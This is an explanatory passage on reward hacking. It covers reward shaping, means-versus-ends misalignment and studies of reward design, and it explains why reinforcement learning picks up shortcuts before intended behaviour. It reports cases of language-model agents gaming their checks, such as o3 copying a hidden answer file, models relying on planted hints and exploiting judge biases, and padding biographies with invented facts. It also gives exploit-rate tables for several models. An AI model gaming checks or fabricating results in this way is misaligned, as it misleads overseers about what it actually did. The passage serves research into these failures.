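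### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm could have removed the gain from circling by deducting as much for riding away as they gave for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell published a general version of this idea in 1999. Klassen (2016) explains it with a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of seminar slides on their paper.

The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for states closer to success. When an action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

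$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the bonus equals the change in potential, so the agent gains points when the potential rises and loses the same number when it falls back.

In Klassen's example, an agent moves along a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary step costs 1 point, and the final step into the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step to the right between positions. A step right then earns +2 and a step back earns −1, exactly as in Boat Race, so the agent gains a point each time it goes back and forth. Going straight to the goal earns 3 × 2 + 100 = 106 points. An agent with no time limit can beat that by going back and forth 107 times, and it scores highest if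 it never reaches the goal.

Suppose the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions. A step right still earns +2, so the agent is still encouraged to move right. But a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it would without shaping.

The shaping terms cancel in the same way on any closed loop. If the agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}$ and returns to $s_0$, the undiscounted bonuses add up to

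$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_0) - \Phi(s_{n-1})] = 0.$$

When the agent goes in a circle, every potential is added once and subtracted once, so the agent gains nothing from the bonus.

With discounting, the bonuses over $n$ steps add up to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term goes to zero as $n$ grows, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. The bonuses therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, so a policy that was best before shaping is still best afterwards. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

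Under the theorem, adding a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy of the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, the game score favoured circling in the lagoon over finishing the course. Even if OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus for progress along the course, circling would still have scored higher.

A lap in Boat Race is also a closed loop, so potential-based bonuses add up to zero over it, just as they do over a step forward and back. Because these bonuses can't give the boat an incentive to complete laps, the designer needs a separate reward, such as a point for crossing a finishing line clockwise. But if the boat can step back over the line without losing a point, it can cross again to earn another, and potential-based shaping would preserve that shortcut too.

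The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns, although the reason for shaping is to speed up learning. The ideal potential for a state is the return that an agent can expect from there under the best policy, but a designer who knew this would already have solved the task, so in practice designers guess. In one of the grid experiments that Klassen describes, moves succeeded about 80% of the time, so the potential was minus the estimated number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. The method's main advantage there was that the results depended less on how large the designer made the bonuses.

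### Treating means as ends

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for reaching a promising state and takes the reward back when the agent leaves. Rewarding the agent for every step it spends in that state can have a very different result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this mistake and distinguishes *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which people want because they lead to something else.

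The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. Each step it tries to move on, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point. From there it can stay, losing 1 point per step, or move on to the terminal goal, where it earns a large reward $M$. It then returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step in the long run, so the agent should always move on.

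Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of $M/20$ for each step at the instrumental goal. The following averages are for $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$.

| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Stays in the common state | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The terminal goal gives 20 times as much reward as the instrumental one, but the agent can reach it only once every 102 steps on average. The instrumental goal gives its reward at every step the agent stays there. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and gets the worst true reward possible in this environment. With these numbers, any instrumental reward above about 0.2 points, or 1% of the terminal reward, is enough to keep the agent there.

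The trap depends on how hard the terminal goal is to reach. If the instrumental goal gives a twentieth of the terminal reward, as in the example, staying there scores higher on the proxy only when $\epsilon$ is below 1/19. When $\epsilon$ is higher, the agent returns to the terminal goal often enough that moving on scores higher. The same reward for progress can therefore be harmless in an easy version of a task and harmful in a hard one, because difficulty changes which policy scores higher.

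Marklund and colleagues also proved a more general result for this environment. They define the *value* of a state as the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards, compared with its long-run average. If the proxy mixes true reward with value, even a small fixed share of value leads to the worst possible outcome when $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

This is consistent with the advice to use expected future return as a potential. The mixed proxy rewards an agent again at every step it stays at the instrumental goal, whereas potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 1$ gives no further bonus for staying, so the agent loses a point per step.

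Designers can make this mistake when they write rewards by hand, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards learned from human choices. When people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard learning method treats this preference as a judgement of only the rewards within each clip, so it assigns reward to the promising position itself.

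In an earlier experiment that Marklund and colleagues discuss, an agent was trained on a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key that would complete the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and left no more reward to collect.

The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of a mixture is probably too restrictive for real settings, and they leave a broader theorem to future work. But they suggest two warning signs for designers. One is that the agent can't return often to the states people really want, and the other is that it can stay indefinitely in some unrewarding state that leads to them.

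### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers could look for such traps before training by working out which policy a reward favours, but most seem to adjust the reward until the results look right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry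 or not and thirsty or not.

One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, +0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and +1 for neither. The best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. The agent gets 0.3 per step there, and if it goes looking for food it risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, when the reward is −1 per step. In the hardest layout of the participant's grid, food and water are nine steps apart, so an agent that walked straight to the food would become thirsty on the way about 61% of the time.

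Booth and colleagues tested each participant's reward by calculating its best policy and checking whether that policy did as well at the real task as the one a correct reward favours. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. Poor training can't explain the failures, because no agent had to learn anything. As in the three-state example, a reward that was adequate when the goal was close could favour a shortcut when it was further away.

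Although every available algorithm could learn the task from a simple reward of 1 for each step the agent wasn't hungry, 97% of participants took the risk of adding shaping.

The main cause of the faulty rewards was that participants judged each state on its own. About 83% reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get the highest number, being both was worst, and the other states belonged in between. But an agent maximises its total reward over many steps, so a mildly good state that it can stay in forever may be worth more than an excellent one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% mentioned anything like this. One of them described an agent collecting positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, yet wrote a reward that led to this behaviour when the food and water were far apart.

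Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one learning method. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents really did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.07). Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

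A designer who has tested a reward with one algorithm therefore can't assume it will work with another. These comparisons aren't direct evidence of reward hacking, though, since an agent can also do badly because it failed to learn. The study covered a single small environment, and professional teams have more than an hour. But their tasks are much larger, and they often have no correct reward to compare their own with.

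### Collections of documented cases

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of loopholes from many projects, using older lists and other researchers' contributions. They attribute such cases to causes including bad reward shaping, incomplete descriptions of the desired outcome, errors in learned rewards and bugs in simulators.

*AI Finds A Way* is a more selective collection of 26 accounts, 16 of them first-hand from the scientists involved. Some are successes, such as AlphaGo's move 37. The collection distinguishes flawed rewards from poorly constrained environments. Developers generally fix a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and a poorly constrained environment by repairing bugs or enforcing rules they had taken for granted.

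A simulated robot claw exploited a flawed reward that depended on people judging, through a single camera, whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

The StarCraft II benchmark provides an example of a poorly constrained environment. In early experiments without shaping rewards, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well, so the agents earned more and more reward and seemed to be learning to fight. Dropping the shaping rewards doesn't remove every loophole, because even when winning is the right thing to reward, the simulator may offer an easier way to win.

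The developers fixed this by changing how the boundary worked. If they had instead penalised agents for leaving the area, *AI Finds A Way* would have classified the case under flawed rewards. Its categories therefore depend partly on which fix the developers chose.

Rewards for exploration can have loopholes too. One developer trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. The agent left its starting room quickly, but then stopped at a spot in the first town with moving water, flowers and passers-by. The animations kept producing new images, so staying there was an easier way to earn rewards than walking to the next town. The developer fixed this by requiring a screen to differ more from earlier ones before it counted as new.

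Two other cases concern how an agent's abilities affect its use of loopholes. In NetHack, researchers gave an agent the task of finding a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent was scored as successful in 40% of attempts, though it had never gone down to look. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in which monsters change appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted it as the Oracle. Earlier algorithms hadn't found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent did because it explored more effectively.

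In Minecraft, an agent that had first learned from videos of human players discovered a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The glitch earned the reward for that item, but the agent couldn't use the item to make anything else. Another version of the agent, which had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, didn't come to rely on the glitch. The researchers thought this was because it already had a stronger habit of crafting basic items properly. *AI Finds A Way* suggests that an agent that reaches the later tasks with larger rewards often enough will abandon the glitch, because it yields less reward overall. Greater skill therefore seems to have made the shortcut unattractive in Minecraft, even though more effective search seems to have uncovered one in NetHack.

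The collections can't show which of these is more common, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. They don't count the training runs in which nothing went wrong. Amusing failures are also more likely to be passed on than dull ones, and games are overrepresented because they take few resources to run. A longer list could mean that hacking has become more frequent, or only that more people are looking for it.

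The cases in *AI Finds A Way* show that competent designers can overlook a loophole, and they often show in detail how an agent used it. The paper also concludes from them that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". That may be true, but 26 hand-picked cases can't establish it.

Controlled studies report how many rewards they examined, but they don't give a general rate of faulty ones. Pan and colleagues made all nine of their proxies faulty on purpose, so their results don't show how often designers make such mistakes by accident. Booth and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They found that 16 of 30 rewards were faulty, but all 30 were for the same small grid.

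## Why a shortcut is often learned before the intended behaviour

In Boat Race, stepping on and off one arrow tile earned exactly as much as sailing laps, the intended behaviour, yet both agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to go back and forth. Because the rewards were equal, the explanation must be in how training changes the policy. At the start of training, a policy usually produces the shortcut more often than the intended behaviour, and training updates strengthen common behaviours faster than rare ones. Whether the agent later abandons the shortcut depends largely on how its score compares with that of the intended behaviour.

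### What the score order implies

Suppose an agent has mostly settled on a shortcut, and in a group of 16 rollouts, 15 take the shortcut and one shows the intended behaviour. Under GRPO, the advantage of that one rollout depends on whether it scores higher or lower than the others.

| Intended behaviour earns | Example | Advantage of the one intended rollout |
|---|---|---|
| More than the shortcut | The Minecraft glitch, which blocked later and larger rewards | +3.9 |
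| The same | Boat Race | 0 |
| Less than the shortcut | CoastRunners | −3.9 |

Exploration can help if the intended behaviour earns more than the shortcut. Training reinforces the intended behaviour strongly whenever it appears, so the problem is getting it to appear often enough. The size of the reward difference hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. An intended rollout that earns 0.51 among shortcuts that earn 0.50 gets the same advantage, +3.9, as one that earns 1.

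If the shortcut and the intended behaviour earn the same reward, exploration may uncover the intended behaviour, but the update doesn't favour it. Which one the agent learns then depends on which was more common, and partly on luck. If the intended behaviour earns less, training makes it rarer even when the agent finds it, so exploration can't help.

The reward alone doesn't always show which behaviour scores higher. Suppose a programming task gives 1 point for passing the tests, whether the solution is honest or faked. If the training method discounts later rewards by 1% per step, a shortcut that takes 10 steps is worth 0.90 points and an honest solution that takes 100 steps is worth 0.37. A penalty on long answers has a similar effect.

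The comparison also assumes that the agent succeeds whenever it attempts the intended behaviour. If passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time while faked ones always pass, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average and a faked one earns 1. Training then favours faking, even though an honest solution that passes earns the same reward.

### Which behaviour turns up first

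A behaviour with probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ rollouts with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose a policy produces the shortcut in 1 rollout in 100 and the intended behaviour in 1 in 10,000. Ten groups of 16 make 160 rollouts, which contain the shortcut with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{160} \approx 80\%$$

and the intended behaviour with probability

$$1 - 0.9999^{160} \approx 1.6\%.$$

The designer would need about 16,000 rollouts for an 80% chance of seeing the intended behaviour at least once. If the policy stayed fixed, the shortcut would appear before the intended behaviour about 99% of the time.

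Shortcuts tend to be more common because they need fewer correct choices. In its first two moves, a boat that moves at random has a 1 in 16 chance of stepping onto the first arrow tile and back. Its chance of completing a clockwise lap in its first eight moves is only 1 in 65,536. For a language model, the starting probability of each behaviour comes mainly from earlier training. A model that has learned to use whatever a prompt contains will probably copy a leaked answer more often than it solves a hard problem.

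Some shortcuts are common even when nobody plants them. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a model on 1,000 multiple-choice logic questions from a law-school admission test. With five options, a random guess earns full reward one time in five, and a model can do somewhat better by always choosing the most common answer in the training data. Accuracy rose sharply on the training questions, while accuracy on test questions stalled or fluctuated.

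The sampling calculation treats the policy as fixed, but the first rewarded shortcut already makes shortcuts more likely in the next batch.

### How a head start grows

A simple model shows how fast this feedback works. Treat each behaviour as a single action, and let the policy give behaviour $a$ a score $\theta_a$, called its *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

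If an agent chooses behaviour $b$ with probability $p_b$ and earns reward $r_b$ for it, its average reward is $J = \sum_b p_b r_b$. The basic policy-gradient method changes each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in that logit would raise $J$.

Increasing $\theta_a$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ raises $p_a$ by $p_a(1-p_a)\delta$ and lowers every other probability $p_b$ by $p_a p_b \delta$. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on the average:

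$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = p_a(1-p_a)r_a - \sum_{b \neq a} p_a p_b r_b = p_a(r_a - J).$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use this formula for the simplest case, where the agent makes one choice and receives its reward. The bracket measures how much better the behaviour is than average. The factor $p_a$ slows learning for rare behaviours, however good they are. In practice, training estimates the gradient from rollouts, and a rare behaviour appears in few of them.

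Suppose the shortcut and the intended behaviour earn the same reward $r$. The difference between their logits then grows at the rate

$$(p_{\text{shortcut}} - p_{\text{intended}})(r - J).$$

As long as some rollouts still fail, $J$ is below $r$, so the more common behaviour pulls further ahead.

In the sampling example, the shortcut starts with a probability of 1% and the intended behaviour with 0.01%. If both earn a reward of 1, and everything else is treated as one failing behaviour that earns 0, the formula shows how these probabilities change during training. By the time the shortcut reaches 99%, the score has risen from 1% to 99%, but the intended behaviour is back at about 0.01%, so the agent has learned almost nothing about the real task. The intended behaviour rises to about 0.05% along the way because training suppresses failures, then falls as the shortcut takes over. The shortcut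 starts out 100 times as common as the intended behaviour and ends up about 9,900 times as common.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derived the same kind of feedback for GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. The expected gap between two equally rewarded solutions grows in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. The paper studies why models lose variety among correct solutions to mathematics problems, but the argument also applies to shortcuts, because a grader that can't detect a shortcut scores it as a correct solution.

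In a small artificial task with three correct outputs, where every probability could be observed throughout training, the policy ended up concentrated on the correct output it had initially preferred. When all outputs started out equally likely, chance differences in the first samples determined which correct output it came to favour. Training therefore doesn't lead to an even mixture of two behaviours that score equally, even when neither starts out more likely.

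Real language models show a similar pattern. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A fake proof should not pass this check, so the experiment isolates the preference for common solutions from reward hacking. They sampled 32 proofs per problem and ranked the correct ones by how likely the original model was to produce them. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never that of the least likely. As a result, the trained model did better than the original when each had up to 16 attempts at a theorem, but worse when each had several hundred.

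The proofs that He and colleagues examined had been sampled during training, so a failure to sample rare proofs can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected a bias in the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the network. Repeating the update several times on each batch reduced the bias, as did giving likely proofs a smaller reward. With that smaller reward and two updates per batch, the model solved 8,065 of 9,600 training problems, compared with 7,860 under ordinary GRPO.

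### When the intended behaviour pays more

The more common behaviour can also win at first when it earns less. Suppose the shortcut earns 0.5 and has probability 0.1, the intended behaviour earns 1.0 and has probability 0.001, and everything else earns nothing. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051, so the logits grow at these rates:

| Behaviour | Probability × (reward − average) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
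| Shortcut | 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.051) | 0.0449 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.001 × (1.0 − 0.051) | 0.00095 |

The shortcut's logit grows about 47 times faster, although the intended behaviour earns twice as much.

In the simple model, the shortcut eventually loses this lead. As it takes over, the average reward approaches 0.5 and the shortcut's growth slows almost to nothing, while the intended behaviour still earns 0.5 more than average. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved that training with the exact gradient eventually reaches the best policy from any starting point, but this can take a long time.

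In one example, three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 5% for the best action, 1% for the second-best and 94% for the worst, it came close to the best policy within 100 updates. When it started with 1% for the best action and 5% for the second-best, the probability of the best action fell at first. The policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

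Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this *self-trapping* and trace it to the remaining failures. When a policy mostly uses the shortcut, occasional failures pull the average reward below what the shortcut earns, so the shortcut's logit keeps growing. It grows at nearly full speed because the shortcut is so common, while the better behaviour's tiny probability limits its growth.

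Under their condition, in the example with rewards of 0.5 and 1.0, the intended behaviour gains on a dominant shortcut only once it is at least half as common as outright failure. In the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the best action must be four times as common as the worst. A smaller difference in reward between the best action and the shortcut makes the shortcut harder to leave.

Mei and Osband tested a method that reduces the influence of worse-than-average actions, especially rare ones, and found that the policy escaped much faster from the same bad start. Their guarantee assumes that the policy can adjust each action separately, and they constructed a counterexample in which actions share parameters, as they do in a neural network. The method also moves the policy towards whatever earns the most proxy reward, so it would help only where the intended behaviour scores higher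 than the shortcut.

The exact gradient includes every behaviour, even those too rare to appear in a training run, but a policy trained on sampled rollouts may never recover from favouring a worse behaviour. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves this for a two-action case using natural policy gradient with a fixed baseline below zero. Any action the agent tries then earns a reward above the baseline and becomes more likely, so with positive probability the agent chooses the worse action forever. The proof doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which compares rewards with the group's average.

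*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) generalises the point with a measure called the *committal rate*, which describes how quickly an algorithm approaches certainty about an action when it samples only that action. An algorithm guaranteed to reach the best policy must have a low committal rate for worse actions. If an agent's first success is a shortcut, learning quickly from it can therefore prevent the agent from reaching the best policy.

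### Lock-in

Once every rollout in a group takes the same shortcut, the rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to learn from. *ExTra* (2026) points out that only the penalty for straying from an earlier model, if the developer uses one, can still change the policy. This penalty may pull the policy away from the shortcut. But if the earlier model produced the intended behaviour once in 10,000 rollouts, returning to it wouldn't make that behaviour common.

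Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a formula for how the signal fades. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts pass a pass-or-fail check, the strength of the update is proportional to

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, the standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is 0.5 when half pass, 0.24 when 15 pass, and 0 when all pass. By one calculation from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would give no training signal because every rollout would get the same reward. Most of these groups probably come from problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, so the figure doesn't measure how often a shortcut gets locked in, but it shows how often training can stop on a task without any error.

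Lock-in matters most when the intended behaviour earns more reward than the shortcut, because then even a single sample of it would help. Lochab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that a solution can't recover once its probability falls far below one divided by the group size. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts would contain the intended behaviour, and that rollout would get an advantage of +3.9. A run of 10,000 groups would include about 16 such groups. Whether that is enough for the behaviour to recover depends on how far the network generalises from one task to another, which the theory leaves out.

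### Making the shortcut harder to use

If agents learn shortcuts first because they are easy to find, they should take longer to learn a shortcut that is harder to find. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by planting answers in mathematics problems. They trained Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 1 for each correct final answer, so copying the planted answer earned the same reward as solving the problem.

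One version of the hint gave the answer outright. In the others, the model had to work it out in one, two or three steps, for example from "3×3+3" instead of 12. With the direct hint, the model reached almost full reward within a few training steps. Each additional step in the hint delayed the rise in reward, but all four versions ended close to 1.0.

In this experiment, the difficulty of decoding the hint affected when the model learned the shortcut but didn't prevent the model from learning it. This fits the sampling argument, because the model at first succeeds less often with a hint that takes more work to decode, and each success makes the next more likely. But even the three-step hint was probably much easier to decode than the problems were to solve, so the experiment doesn't show how hard a hint must be before the model learns to solve the problems instead.

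A high reward alone can't show whether the model copied the answer or solved the problem. In related runs with a smaller Qwen model, Wang, Joshi and colleagues checked by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. The model trained with hints then failed, so it had been relying on them. Even when only about a quarter of the training problems contained hints, the model learned to use them where they appeared.

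Wang, Pham and colleagues later reused the direct-hint setup, with the answer disguised as a problem number. By about step 20, more than 90% of the model's responses depended on the hint, while its accuracy on test problems had stalled. Someone watching only the training reward would have thought the model was rapidly improving at mathematics.

### Finding a shortcut and making it routine

A shortcut's difficulty can affect both how soon a model finds it and how quickly its use then spreads. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) separate these effects in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, one language model, the judge, scores another model's answers against a list of criteria. They call a flaw in the judge more *discoverable* if hacking begins sooner, and more *exploitable* if hacking then spreads faster. Neither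 term covers the size of the shortcut's reward, which they varied separately.

One judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second checked for a planted feature that added 0.5 to the reward. The feature could be certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed format. A good answer therefore scored higher with this hack than without it.

Researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, planting one feature in each of eight runs. Hacking began in six runs, between steps 68 and 478. They counted it as having begun only when there was a gap between the two rewards and high-scoring answers frequently used the feature.

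They attributed the differences in timing to how closely each feature was linked to good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They measured this link with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

| Planted feature | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
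|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

One explanation is that reinforcing good answers also reinforces any feature linked to them. The feature becomes more common before the policy has learned to use it for its own sake, so the policy encounters the bonus for it earlier in training.

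This is plausible, but six runs are weak support for it, and some of the additional runs are evidence against it. When the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0 instead of 0.5, the fixed format had a higher odds ratio than the certain words in medical answers, yet its onset was about 200 steps later. How common a feature is at the start may matter as much as its link to quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no hacking because the rewarded features were rare. One run rewarded blessings in instruction-following answers and the other rewarded a fixed format in medical answers, both of which are unusual.

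Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the required format in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% or more for each of the other features.

A larger bonus mainly made hacking begin earlier. When the bonus was raised from 0.3 to 1.0, hacking started at step 70 instead of step 133 for words expressing certainty in medical answers, and at step 262 instead of step 316 for the fixed format. Use of the format then took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. This similar pace may be partly because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which a larger bonus also increases.

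### Models that were slow to learn hacks

A model may not learn to use a loophole within an affordable training run. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking on purpose. The research group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code, while others were hard for the best open models of the time. Each problem contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

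EleutherAI mainly trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, using single and repeated attempts, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the exploitable checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because many apparent hacks were genuine but faulty solutions that passed weak tests.

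The group then stopped trying to produce the behaviour through reward. It trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

These two models were about equally able to hack when asked, but one was far more likely to do so unasked. The gradient formula depends on this tendency, since $p$ is how often the policy actually produces the shortcut in training. That rate may be close to zero even for a model that could produce the shortcut on request. EleutherAI suggests that Qwen learned slowly under reward because it had a weaker tendency to carry hacking over to new problems. That is a reasonable guess, but the group hadn't yet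 trained GPT-OSS with the same rewards for comparison.

The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen models learned other shortcuts readily. Qwen2.5 learned to copy hints within a few steps, and Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the judge in six of eight runs. In both experiments, one trick worked on many problems, so each success made the next one more likely. EleutherAI's problems, by contrast, needed 26 different tricks. Learning to add a comment on one problem wouldn't help a model on another that required altering the test inputs, unless the model also learned to look for exploits in general.

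The results with and without instructions also show how much a prompt can change the starting probabilities. An instruction to look for hacks makes every exploit more common, and training on examples of cheating can do the same if the model generalises from them. The starting policy doesn't determine on its own when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same initial model can start hacking at very different steps under different training recipes.

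## Why harder tasks bring more shortcuts

Training strengthens a behaviour faster when the policy often succeeds with it. On a harder task, the intended behaviour succeeds less often, while a shortcut such as copying a leaked answer may stay as easy as before. This is the basic reason to expect more reward hacking on harder tasks, and most experiments support that expectation. But tasks can be hard in several ways, and experiments often change more than one of these at once.

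### Four ways for a task to be complex

A task can be harder because it needs more steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any mistake spoils the result. It completes a 12-step task in 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of attempts and a 23-step task in 0.9²³ ≈ 9%. A two-step shortcut works 81% of the time on either task, so it is about three times as reliable as honest work on the shorter task and nine times as reliable on the longer one. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so extra steps usually lower their success rate by less than in this example.

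A task can also be harder because it has more conditions to satisfy at once, and an agent can earn reward by neglecting the hardest one. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies. The reward depended on the number of facts, the share that a checker could confirm from Wikipedia, and the quality of the writing, with the number of facts counted double. Training raised the average number of facts from about 5 to more than 14 but lowered the confirmed share from 23% to 11%. A detailed and accurate biography would have earned more, but inventing facts was easier than getting them right. When the number of facts didn't count double, the confirmed share rose to 49% and the paragraphs grew only slightly longer.

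Sometimes an agent can't check its own result, for example because its program has to work on data it never sees. It then can't tell whether honest work has succeeded or needs more effort.

Finally, a task may come with a larger environment, with more files, tools and checks that could contain a loophole, even if the honest work is no harder. If each file independently had a 1% chance of containing a loophole, the chance of at least one would be about 10% with 10 files and 63% with 100.

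### Doubling the honest effort

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tried to make honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The benchmark tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of computer work: processing data to train a prediction model, tracing faults in server logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. The agents could run commands and Python code, and had 15 minutes per task. Their instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

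In one task, the agent had to find the identifiers of certain requests in a 50-megabyte log file. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls, each of which runs a command or some code. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the task description didn't mention, and copied them in two tool calls.

Thaman logged every command and used fixed rules to flag exploits such as reading answer files, altering the scoring code or inventing intermediate results. A manual check found 3 wrong flags among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs.

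Each task had a standard and a hard version. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
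| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
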